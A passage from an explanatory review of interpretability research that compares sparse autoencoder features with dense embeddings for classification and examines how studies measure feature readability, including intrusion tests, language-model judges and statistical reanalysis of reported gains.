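| Macro F1 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 26.6 |
| Macro AUC | 92.5 | 91.7 | 95.9 |

Under equal conditions, DILA scored slightly higher on F1 and slightly lower on AUC. All three differences are under one point, though each is larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.2 for micro F1 and 0.4 for macro F1. The sparse attention layer therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy.

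The published dense model, however, has a micro F1 of 59.6, well above DILA's 54.9. The dense model's developers trained it on batches of 16 notes. Wu and colleagues couldn't fit batches that large on their hardware, and they think this may explain the gap. DILA might gain as much from larger batches, but nobody has shown that it does.

The result also doesn't show that the features contain enough information to classify the notes, because DILA still computes its class scores from the dense embeddings.

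### Sparse probing

A direct test is to train one classifier on the features and another on the embeddings they came from, then compare their accuracy. When the embeddings come from a frozen network, such a classifier is called a probe. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network represents and for practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests to a language model. In sparse probing, the probe uses only a few features of a dictionary.

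Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of this kind in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page, whether one sentence implies another, or whether a tweet is happy. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the embedding of the last token. For the sparse probe, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

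Kantamneni and colleagues trained the dense probes with five methods, ranging from logistic regression to boosted decision trees and small neural networks. With so many probes and tasks, some sparse probe will beat the dense ones on some task by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and applies it to the test data. They then asked whether this practitioner would do better with sparse probes among the options than without them.

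With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner would have chosen a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test result was slightly worse than without sparse probes. The main results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. Across eight types of autoencoder, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, newer types tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

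In an earlier post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels argued that probing might be a real use for sparse autoencoders. After more experiments, they added a note that their results were "now substantially more negative".

For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on the original embeddings, trained on the same number of labels. They think a dictionary is more worthwhile when people want to reuse its features for many questions or look for concepts they haven't yet defined.

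### Few labels and wrong labels

When training data are abundant and clean, sparse features can help little, because a dense probe can learn the right direction from the examples. Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse features to help more when data were scarce or faulty. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of randomly flipped labels from zero to half. Sparse probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any of these settings.

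This is surprising, at least for very small training sets. If a dictionary has a clear feature for the target, a probe should need only a few examples to find it. Perhaps the dictionaries often have no such feature, or a few examples aren't enough to pick it out from thousands of others. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even a perfect dictionary might give a probe only a mild advantage.

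Sparse features did perform better in one experiment with wrong labels. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled by people as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text was often active on sentences that were labelled grammatical but contained errors. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, this single feature matched the majority vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 features and then dense logistic regression.

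A probe limited to one feature has little capacity to learn the annotators' mistakes, which may be why it did so well on the mislabelled sentences. But all three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The dense probe also identified many of the mislabelled sentences. The experiment with randomly flipped labels showed no such advantage for sparse features, perhaps because real annotation errors follow patterns that a dense probe can learn.

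### How the tokens are combined

Many labels depend on the whole text, but a probe on the last token can use only the information the language model has carried forward to that point. Such a probe can also rely on superficial differences in how texts end. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops, and the AI-written texts were more likely to end with one.

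A classifier can instead pool, or combine, the embeddings of all the tokens. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues took the highest value of each feature over the text and found that sparse probes did slightly better than dense ones. However, they pooled the dense dimensions in the same way, which puts the dense probe at a disadvantage.

In the earlier example with three directions, a token that contains concept 2 at strength 2 has the embedding $(-1,\ 1.73)$ and the code $(0, 2, 0)$. If the other tokens have embeddings and codes near zero, the maximum over all tokens is still 2 for feature 2, but about 0 for the first embedding dimension, so the −1 is lost. Taking the maximum suits features because they are zero unless their concept is present, but a dense dimension can also carry information in its low values.

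Kantamneni and colleagues combined the tokens' dense embeddings in a more suitable way, using an attention probe that works much like label attention with a single label.

They compared the methods on 60 of their tasks, chosen at random. Sparse probes on the last token beat the dense baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Sparse probes with pooling beat dense probes on 19.6% of tasks, but the dense probes still used only the last token. When the dense probes could also use attention, and both methods could use either pooling or the last token, the sparse probes won on only 8.7% of tasks. More than half of the apparent advantage of pooled sparse probes therefore came from the weak baseline.

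This may explain why *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, its sparse classifiers beat dense baselines on safety-related datasets. The classifiers combined features from several tokens, recorded only whether each feature was active, and used the whole dictionary rather than a small selection. The dense baselines used a single token.

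The baseline probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that both studies looked at pooling, so its use alone can't explain it either. The studies also differ in their data and in how they selected features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried recording only whether each feature was active, but this made no significant difference. Settling the question would require comparing Gallifant and colleagues' classifiers with a dense attention probe on the same data.

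### Training and test data that differ

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse probes on eight tasks after changing the test texts, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The sparse probes often did worse than dense logistic regression, although one might expect readable concepts to carry over to new kinds of text better than arbitrary dense directions do.

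One probe task was to detect whether a sentence mentions a living room. A single feature achieved an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature responded to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English training data but didn't reveal this limit. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant helped in two of the three tasks where Kantamneni and colleagues tried it, but the gains were small, far smaller than the losses from the change of data.

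Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result in 2025 on a task of more practical importance. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, then tested them on a different kind of request from those in training. Linear probes on the dense embeddings did better than probes on sparse autoencoder features, and they also took little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

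The AI-text detectors of Dugan and colleagues, from 2026, seem to contradict these findings. The dense detector is Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on about 610,000 documents by people and a variety of language models. One sparse version uses the features of this fine-tuned model, and another uses those of the original Gemma 2 2B. In both, Dugan and colleagues adapted the dictionaries to the detection data and kept only features with accurate descriptions. The AUC, in percent, was:

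| Test data | Fine-tuned detector, dense | Features of the fine-tuned detector | Features of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 99.8 | 99.2 | 96.9 |
| First shifted set | 92.5 | 91.1 | 96.8 |
| Second shifted set | 85.6 | 82.4 | 95.3 |
| RAID, a separate benchmark | 93.6 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

The first two columns compare the same network with and without a dictionary. The sparse version loses between 0.6 and 3.2 points. The loss is larger when the threshold limits false positives to 5% of human texts. At that threshold, the dense detector caught 77.9% of the AI-written texts in the first shifted set, and the sparse version caught 67.9%. On RAID, the figures were 74.9% and 64.5%.

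The detector that used sparse features of the original model did worse than the fine-tuned detector on familiar data but much better on the shifted sets. But the two detectors differ in more than sparsity. Fine-tuning adjusted the whole network to the training documents, including any quirks they had, while the sparse-feature detector left the network unchanged and learned only how to weight the features. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the original model had already learned to represent AI-written text during its general training. If so, a dense linear probe on the original model might do just as well on the shifted sets. The main results don't include such a probe, so they can't show whether sparse features caused the gain.

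Restricting the detectors to features with accurate descriptions lowered the AUC by varying amounts. On the second shifted set, the AUC fell by only 0.6 points for the original model's features with the adapted dictionaries, but by 6 points with dictionaries that were trained on general text and not adapted.

Dugan and colleagues' other task, detecting AI-written peer reviews, provides almost no evidence of how much accuracy a classifier loses by using sparse features, because every detector they trained, including one based on simple grammatical statistics, was nearly perfect on reviews like those in the training data.

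### How many features a classifier needs

Accuracy also depends on how many sparse features a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes were more accurate with more features and with higher-L0 dictionaries, while dictionary size mattered little.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tried classifiers with as few as one feature. They trained Matryoshka dictionaries on embeddings of about 910,000 CT and MRI images. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, which specializes in biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general image model. They tested the classifiers on recognizing anatomy in images from three institutions that had contributed no training images.

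Ten features retained 87.8% of the dense embedding's AUC for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3. These percentages understate the loss because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of BiomedParse's dense AUC of 0.907. Wesp and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a version of BiomedParse with random weights, and these reached AUCs of 0.606 to 0.651, or about 67% to 72% of the dense result.

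AUC is more informative when measured from 0.5, the score expected from guessing. By that measure, ten features kept about 73% of BiomedParse's advantage over guessing and 61% of DINOv3's. That is a lot for ten features from a dictionary of thousands, but the remaining errors could matter in medicine. Adding more features brought diminishing gains. The best sparse codes retained 90.2% and 93.0% of the dense AUC, or about 78% and 85% of the advantage over guessing, so a clear loss remained.

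Reconstruction quality predicted these losses poorly. The BiomedParse dictionaries explained 89% to 94% of the variance in the embeddings and the DINOv3 dictionaries only 65% to 84%, yet the best DINOv3 code lost less accuracy. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of Kantamneni and colleagues' research, criticizes the field for relying on reconstruction error and similar measures instead of testing dictionaries on useful tasks.

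When a reconstruction replaces the embedding in a frozen system, keeping more features also reduces the loss in performance. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured this for a search engine that ranks passages by how well their embeddings match a query's embedding. Ranking differs from classification but depends on embeddings in a similar way. The ranking score, which is 1 if a relevant passage always comes first, fell from 0.411 with the original embeddings to 0.328 with reconstructions from 32 active features and 0.371 with 128. Using 128 features instead of 32 recovered about half of the loss, but a person would have to read four times as many features for each passage.

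## How is the readability of a feature measured?

A feature is readable if a person can tell which inputs activate it, including inputs they haven't seen before. To test this, researchers show a judge some inputs that activate the feature, then set a task that is hard to do without recognizing what those inputs have in common. The judge may be a person or a language model. The tasks differ in how well a judge can do by guessing:

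| Test | The judge's task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, six items | Find the one item that does not activate the feature | 17% |
| Intrusion, five items | The same, with one item fewer | 20% |
| Choice between two images | Pick the image that strongly activates the feature | 50% |
| Detection | Decide from a description whether a text activates the feature | 50% if half the texts do |
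| Fuzzing | Decide from a description whether a marked token activates the feature | 50% if half the marked tokens do |
| Simulation | Predict from a description how strongly each token activates the feature | A correlation of 0 |
| Rubric | Grade the feature or its description on a written scale | None |
| Agreement with a summary | Accept or reject a proposed summary | None |

A score of 80% is more impressive when the judge is choosing among five items than between two. A judge who guesses at random whenever they don't know the answer must know it 75% of the time to score 80% with five items, but only 60% of the time with two.

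### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the intrusion test for topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of topics. The researchers took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder, shuffled the six and asked judges to find the intruder. Most people can easily pick out "apple" from "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". The intruder had to be improbable in the topic being tested but probable in another, so that judges couldn't reject it just for being a rare word.

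Later studies of word vectors mostly used four top words and one intruder. Faruqui and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a feature and rank the vocabulary by its value on that feature.
2. Take the four highest-ranked words.
3. Draw an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. It must be in the top 10% for some other feature.
4. Shuffle the five words and have a judge pick the one that doesn't belong.
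5. Repeat with other features and count how often judges pick the intruder.

One of their items was made up of the words "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity". The first four are the top words of one sparse feature. "Identity" is the intruder, a top word of another feature along with "relationships", "connections" and "relations". Most people would probably get this right, but perhaps for different reasons. One judge might think of branches of engineering, while another might notice that "identity" is the only word that can't be an adjective. A correct answer is evidence that the four words have something in common, but it doesn't show what the judge thought that was.

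Judges can also agree on a wrong answer. One of Chang and colleagues' topics had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis" as the intruder, so the topic scored below chance even though the other four words clearly fit together.

Agreement between judges is poor evidence of readability. When Subramanian and colleagues tested the original dense GloVe dimensions, judges answered correctly only 23% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Yet at least two of the three judges chose the same word for 76% of the items, compared with the 52% expected from three people guessing evenly among five words.

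### Choices that change an intrusion score

Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 of their 1,000 features, chosen at random. Only the random sample supports a claim about the whole dictionary, because dimensions with high variance may be more or less readable than the rest.

The choice of intruder affects how hard the test is. Chang and colleagues found that one type of topic model predicted new text well but did badly with human judges. They suggest that its topics were so closely related that an intruder from one could almost belong in another. Large dictionaries may have the same problem when features split. A word from a geometry feature would be hard to spot among the top words of an algebra feature, even if both features were clear.

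A feature's measured readability also depends on the judges' instructions and background knowledge. Chang and colleagues told their judges to consider the meanings of words, not grammar or spelling. A feature for words that start with S would probably fail under that rule, even though it is easy to describe. Chang and colleagues also removed names of people and places from the texts because the early tests had required too much general knowledge.

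Studies also differ in how they combine the judges' answers. Faruqui and colleagues averaged the accuracy of three judges, whereas Subramanian and colleagues took a majority vote and chose at random when all three gave different answers. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time and errors are spread evenly over the other four words, the vote is right 72% of the time. Chance accuracy is 20% with either method, so voting gives the same judges a higher score relative to chance.

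A single test item is weak evidence of whether a feature is readable. Wu and colleagues included items built from random medical tokens in their tests of DILA, the classifier for medical notes. Their two medical experts picked the supposed intruder in 23% and 19% of these items, about as often as expected from guessing, and a language model picked it in 193 of 1,000. A meaningless feature has about a one-in-five chance of passing a single five-token item, so judging a particular feature requires several items.

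### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) developed a test for image classifiers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used feature maps from InceptionV1, each containing one detector's outputs across the whole image. A judge sees nine images that activate the detector strongly, nine that activate it least, and two new images. The judge has to say which of the two new images also activates it strongly.

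Judges were right 92% of the time when shown photographs as examples, and 82% of the time when shown artificial images generated to activate the detector as strongly as possible. Judges who saw no examples did little better than chance.

Judges did much better when they saw more examples. In a second experiment, those who saw a single strongly activating photograph were right 73% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and it mattered little whether the researchers picked the detectors by hand for their clarity or at random.

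Borowski and colleagues chose one new image with very high activation and one with very low activation, and described the resulting accuracy as an upper bound. Two images with more similar activations would be harder to tell apart.

Using the extremes also allows judges to answer without recognizing the pattern that activates the detector, a problem that Colin and colleagues call a semantic confound. Suppose a neuron detects fish scales. The images that activate it most all show fish, those that activate it least show dogs, and the two new images show a fish and a dog. A judge can choose the fish without noticing the scales, and would give the same answer if the neuron detected fins or water. In one of Colin and colleagues' trials, seeing that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys was easier than working out what it was.

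In their second experiment, they tried to make the two sets of examples show the same kinds of object. They looked up the object labels of the nine strong images and searched the 400 weakest images for nine with matching labels. Where they couldn't find enough, they accepted looser matches from broader categories, going as many as four levels up in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. They found a set for 79 of the 80 units.

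After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that the control had only partly worked. Average accuracy changed by less than three points for both neurons and dictionary elements, so either few judges had relied on the object category or many still could.

### Grades and proposed summaries

Some researchers ask a rater for an opinion instead of setting a task with a right answer. With a rubric, they define each grade, show the rater examples with the active parts marked, and collect a grade. Bricken and colleagues used this method to grade 162 features and neurons, with examples from the whole range of activation. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade how relevant a proposed interpretation was to each text and its activations.

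With a rubric, raters can give partial credit to a feature that is mostly about one thing. But the grades have no chance level, and a lenient rater will give any dictionary high grades, so grades are useful mainly for comparisons by the same raters. According to Colin and colleagues, a single author did all the grading for Bricken and colleagues, so it's impossible to tell how much the grades depended on that person's standards.

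Wu and colleagues had their two medical experts, a physician and a medical scientist in training, check DILA's feature summaries. The experts looked at a feature's tokens, said whether they agreed with the summary, and rated their confidence from 1 (unsure) to 4 (certain). This takes little of an expert's time. But the experts checked each summary against the examples used to write it, so their agreement is not evidence that the summary would predict new cases. The language model also summarized only the features for which it had found the intruder, which excluded many of the least readable ones.

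### Language models as judges

People can't test every feature in a dictionary of 65,000. An early automatic method used no judge. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) took the ten sentences with the highest values on a dimension and averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs, based on word vectors. One dimension whose top sentences all described something lying on something else scored −2.32. Another, with no apparent theme, scored −3.12, the same as the average for random pairs of sentences. They also scored ten random sentences with nonzero values on the dimension, to see how far the theme extended beyond the top ranks. A method like this can only find the kinds of similarity that its measure captures.

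Most automated interpretation scores now come from language models and depend on a written description. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, obtained theirs in three steps:

1. They recorded where each feature was active in 10 million tokens of text.
2. They showed a language model 40 short texts that activate the feature, four from each of ten levels of strength, with the active tokens marked. The model wrote a description.
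3. They gave the description to a language model and measured how well it could predict the feature's activity.

The third step can use simulation, detection or fuzzing. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's value at every token, and the score measures how closely the predictions follow the real values. This takes so much computation that Paulo and colleagues used it for only 50 features per dictionary, compared with about 500 for the other two methods. In detection, the model predicts whether a text activates the feature anywhere. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature is active at a marked token in the text. Paulo and colleagues used 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts for both detection and fuzzing.

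For a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, the average scores were 80.5% for fuzzing, 75.8% for detection and 0.35 for simulation. Since the same dictionary can get such different scores, an interpretation score is hard to understand without knowing which method produced it.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it could result from an unreadable feature or a poor description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object that these methods assume a readable feature's meaning can be put into a few words. A person may recognize a pattern without being able to describe it.

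### Intrusion with whole texts

Paulo and Belrose therefore returned to the intrusion test, using passages of 32 tokens instead of single words. Four of the five passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by size, so they activate it at a similar strength. The fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate the feature but activates others. The active tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder, so that a judge can't identify it by a lack of highlighting. An observant judge might still notice that the random highlights look out of place.

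The two researchers judged the features in the human test themselves, using 56 features from dictionaries for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Chance accuracy was 20%, and they averaged 65% overall and 78% on the passages with the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. These proportions are rough because most features had only 10 to 20 items. With 15 items, a feature's score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

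People who build and study dictionaries know what kinds of features to expect, so outsiders might do worse. The researchers also saw several items for each feature and could have learned its pattern. They shuffled the order of the features to reduce this effect. The language models judged each item separately.

The human scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.64 with those of the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B. On a separate set of 40 features with three to five items each, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had correlations of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. A good language model can therefore rank features much as a person would. But Paulo and Belrose rated most features as more readable than the model did, so a model's scores are more reliable for comparing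 dictionaries than for estimating how many features people can read.

Scores based on descriptions correlated less strongly with the human intrusion scores, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Some of this gap may come from poor descriptions, and some from differences between the tasks.

### Weak activations

Accuracy in the intrusion test was up to 20 points higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest. Accuracy on the weakest was still well above chance, so they carry some meaning, but a test that uses only the strongest activations will make most features look clearer than they are.

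Paulo and Belrose also checked whether a feature's strong and weak activations mean the same thing. In this version, all five passages activate the feature, and the odd one out differs only in how strongly it does so. If a feature had the same meaning at every strength, judges could do no better than guess. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time when it came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four came from the strongest tenth. Some features may measure the degree of something, such as how angry a text is, and others may respond weakly to things that don't fit their description.

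Tests that use only strong activations would miss both possibilities, even though weak activations can also contribute to a classifier's score.

### A second comparison of people and models

In 2026, Jin and colleagues checked the automated scores for C²R, their method for reducing feature absorption, against the judgments of three people recruited at a university. For each of 30 features, the annotators read 15 activating texts, wrote their own description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. GPT-5-mini made predictions for the same features, and on average, 97.3% of its answers matched the annotators'.

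Most of the texts in such a test can be easy to judge. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the description is about round or circular shapes, and most of the 15 texts, including one about a Syrian widow and another about Facebook, have nothing to do with shapes. The model and a person can easily agree that these don't activate the feature. However, the easy cases can't account for all of the agreement. If the model and the person each picked a random third of the texts, their answers would match only about 56% of the time.

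The more serious limitation is that such a test hardly penalizes an overly broad description, like "stop" in Gao and colleagues' example. Only one of the 15 texts is a borderline case. It mentions the "eleventh round" of a sporting event, which uses the word "round" but doesn't refer to a shape. Without more such cases, the test can't distinguish a feature for round shapes from a feature for the word "round".

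The correlation between the human and model scores was lower than the match rate might suggest, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three annotators. Each feature's score depends on 15 predictions, so one different answer changes it by almost 0.07. The average score was above 0.9, so scores also varied little between features, which tends to lower the correlation.

### Inputs that a feature misses

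Suppose an "insult" feature is active for only 30 of every 100 insulting comments. Every example that activates it is an insult, so judges would easily recognize the pattern and could do very well in an intrusion test, even though the feature misses the other 70. A detection test would not do much to reveal these misses either, because its non-activating texts usually come from a random sample, which would contain few of the missed insults. Features with absorption, such as the "starts with S" feature that misses "short", have the same problem.

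Finding cases where a feature fails to activate requires inputs that should activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test in which a language model generates new texts similar to those that activate the feature. The score is the share of new texts that also activate it. Some features that looked readable from their original activating texts had only moderate or low scores.

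The test depends on the new texts sharing the relevant property, so the researchers had people check that they did. In early trials, they also gave the language model a description of the feature, but this made the new texts less likely to activate it, possibly because the description drew attention away from details that mattered.

### Effects on the output

These tests concern the inputs that activate a feature, so they can't show whether the feature affects a decision. Colin and colleagues checked this separately, using gradients to estimate how strongly the classifier's scores depended on the neurons and dictionary elements they tested.

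Paulo and Belrose point to other methods in which researchers change a feature and see whether its description predicts the effect on the model's output. They had also tried a more demanding test, in which they replaced the features' real values inside a running language model with values predicted from written descriptions. If the descriptions captured everything important, the model should have worked almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative.

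## Do people understand sparse features better than dense dimensions?

In all the comparisons below, people did better with sparse features than with dense dimensions. The advantage ranged from 4 percentage points to almost 50, and in one study it was too small to rule out chance.

| Study | Dense dimensions tested | Judges | Dense score | Sparse score | Scores after allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
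| Faruqui and colleagues | Four sets of word vectors | Three people | 57% | 71% | 46% and 64% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | Crowd workers, majority vote | 23% | 68% | 4% and 60% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | Crowd workers, majority vote | 26% | 75% | 8% and 69% |
| Wu and colleagues (DILA) | A layer inside label attention | Two medical experts | 43%, 42% | 67%, 69% | 29%, 28% and 59%, 61% |
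| Wu and colleagues (AutoCodeDL) | A medical language model's embedding | Medical experts | 45% | 49%, 56% | 31% and 36%, 45% |
| Colin and colleagues, first experiment | Neurons in ResNet-50 | Online recruits | 78.8% | 83.5% | 58% and 67% |
| Colin and colleagues, second experiment | Neurons in ResNet-50 | Online recruits | 76.2% | 85.1% | 52% and 70% |
| Colin and colleagues, third experiment | Neurons in VGG16 | Online recruits | 77.1% | 81.5% | 54% and 63% |

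The last column adjusts the scores for guessing, assuming that a judge either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. This makes tests with different chance levels easier to compare. After the adjustment, the 9-point advantage in Colin and colleagues' second experiment, where judges chose between two images, is about as large as the 14-point advantage in Faruqui and colleagues' test, where they chose among five words.

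Judges' favoritism toward the dictionaries probably doesn't explain the direction of these results. The medical experts in the AutoCodeDL study collaborated with the researchers, but the crowd workers and online recruits had no such connection, and their results include both the largest advantage and some of the smallest. These tests also have right answers, so a sympathetic judge can't simply give the dictionaries higher marks.

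### Word vectors

Faruqui and colleagues gave their three judges 100 items from the original word vectors and 100 from the sparse codes. The judges' accuracy was higher with the sparse codes, rising from 61% to 71%, from 53% to 70% and from 56% to 72%. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and agreement between the judges rose from 70% to 77%. The paper's text describes the rise from 57% to 71% as a rise in agreement, but its results show that these figures are accuracies.

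The top words for one of the original dimensions were "combat", "guard", "honor", "bow", "trim" and "naval", while those for one sparse feature were "fracture", "breathing", "wound", "tissue" and "relief". The sparse feature's list is clearer, although "relief" could belong to many lists.

A test with 100 items of each kind can't measure the advantage precisely. A rough 95% interval for the 14-point difference is 1 to 27 points if the judges tended to succeed on the same items, or about 6 to 22 points if their answers were unrelated.

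Subramanian and colleagues ran a larger test of SPINE, with 300 items for each set of vectors and three crowd workers per item. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, far smaller than the 45-point and 49-point advantages.

Majority voting accounts for some of the gap. If the workers' errors were independent, a vote that is right 68% of the time would imply that a single worker is right about 57% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since all three workers chose the same word on 47% of these items, compared with the 19% expected from independent errors. Even at 57%, single workers would have done about 35 points better with SPINE than with GloVe.

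### Why the same method scored 71% and then 28%

Subramanian and colleagues also made sparse codes with Faruqui and colleagues' method and gave them to the same pool of workers. These codes scored only 28% when built from GloVe and 42% when built from word2vec. The GloVe score was not clearly better than that of the original GloVe dimensions.

The most likely explanation is the choice of dimensions. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 with the highest variance in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues tested a random sample of sparse features and all the original dimensions. High-variance dimensions may be easier to read, because a feature that is strongly active for many words has more evidence for its direction than one that is rarely used.

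The scores for the dense vectors support this explanation. They were also lower in the second study, at 23% and 26% instead of 57%, even though nobody had retrained a dictionary for them. A difference in the test or the vectors must therefore have lowered the scores. The choice of dimensions is an obvious difference, but the judges and the vocabulary also differed, and two of Faruqui and colleagues' four sets of vectors were neither GloVe nor word2vec.

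Choosing by variance may also have favoured the sparse codes in the original comparison. For GloVe, 25 dimensions are 8% of the original 300 but 0.8% of the 3,000 sparse features. In the smallest sets, with 48 and 50 dimensions, the judges saw about half of the dense dimensions but at most 5% of the sparse features. If readability rises with variance, Faruqui and colleagues compared the most readable sparse features with a much broader selection of dense dimensions. A random sample would then show an advantage smaller than 14 points.

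Differences in tuning may explain why SPINE did so much better than the older method on the same test. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings for the coherence of each feature's top words, which is close to what an intrusion test measures. They ran the older method with its recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for longer codes, based on performance on a word-similarity task. A fairer test would tune both methods for coherence and show the same judges both random and high-variance features.

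### One rater, 162 features and neurons

In the comparison by Bricken and colleagues, the only rater, Adam Jermyn, did not know which of the 162 units were dictionary features and which were neurons. He gave separate grades, 412 in all, to examples from different levels of activation.

The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Jermyn gave a 0 when he could not form any hypothesis about what a neuron represented, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This large difference doesn't depend on looking only at the strongest examples.

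The comparison left out 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active, so the result applies only to features that are regularly active. The grades also depended partly on whether a feature's effect on the model's next-word predictions matched its proposed meaning. A unit with a puzzling effect would therefore lose points even if a person could easily understand which inputs activate it.

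Blinding prevents a rater from deliberately favouring one type of unit, but an experienced rater might still recognize a polysemantic neuron from its examples. It's hard to know whether this affected the grades.

### DILA's medical experts

For DILA, Wu and colleagues asked their two medical experts to find the intruder for 100 randomly chosen features. The experts scored 67% and 69% on the dictionary features and 43% and 42% on the dense dimensions.

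The paper's abstract describes the features as "at least 50 percent" more understandable, which is a relative gain. The increase from 43% to 67% is a relative gain of 56%, or 24 percentage points, and the increase from 42% to 69% is a relative gain of 64%, or 27 percentage points.

It's easy to estimate how uncertain these gains are. For two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, each based on 100 separate items, the standard error of the difference is

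$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

For proportions of 0.67 and 0.43, the standard error of the difference is 0.068, so the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 37 percentage points. For the other expert, it is about 14 to 40. The corresponding intervals for the relative gain are 20% to 103% and 26% to 114%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the advantage, but the true relative gain could easily be below 50%.

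Relative gains also depend on whether scores are corrected for guessing. With the correction, the first expert's scores become 59% and 29%, and the relative gain rises from 56% to 104% for the same answers. The difference in percentage points is harder to misread.

The two experts' results are very similar, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one person's medical knowledge. But if both experts judged the same features, their agreement can't show what the results would have been for a different sample of features.

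The dense dimensions were less readable on average than the sparse features, but the experts could still interpret some of them. In one, they saw a connection between smoking and heart problems that the language model missed.

### 3,524 features against 263 dimensions

Wu and colleagues also gave the intrusion test to a language model with medical training. It identified 3,524 dictionary features but only 263 dense dimensions. They interpret the difference as evidence that superposition had hidden more than 3,000 readable concepts.

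Most of this increase comes from the size of the dictionary. The language model had 6,088 active features to identify but only 768 dense dimensions, so the shares were 58% and 34%. The ratio of the two counts is

$$\frac{3524}{263} \approx 13.4 \approx 7.9 \times 1.7$$

The dictionary has 7.9 times as many coordinates as the dense layer, and each is 1.7 times as likely to pass the test. Even if people could read only 34% of its features, the dictionary would have about 2,080 readable ones, eight times as many as the dense layer.

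Some features and dimensions also passed by luck. If the language model knew the answer for a share $k$ of them and guessed one time in five on the rest, then

$$k + 0.2(1 - k) = 0.58$$

which gives a $k$ of about 47% for the dictionary. The same calculation gives 18% for the dense dimensions. The estimated counts fall to about 2,900 readable features and 140 readable dimensions. The dictionary's relative advantage is larger after this correction, but the absolute number of concepts is smaller than the reported count.

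Even 2,900 readable features may represent fewer than 2,900 concepts, because feature splitting can give several features nearly the same meaning and an intrusion test judges each one separately. However, Wu and colleagues automatically counted the 241 features with fewer than four examples as failures, and some of these might have been readable with more text.

### Agreement with summaries

The difference was much smaller when the experts judged written summaries. They accepted 83% and 92% of the summaries for dictionary features, compared with 79% and 82% for dense dimensions. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 3.85 and 3.80 for dictionary features, and 3.79 and 3.44 for dense dimensions.

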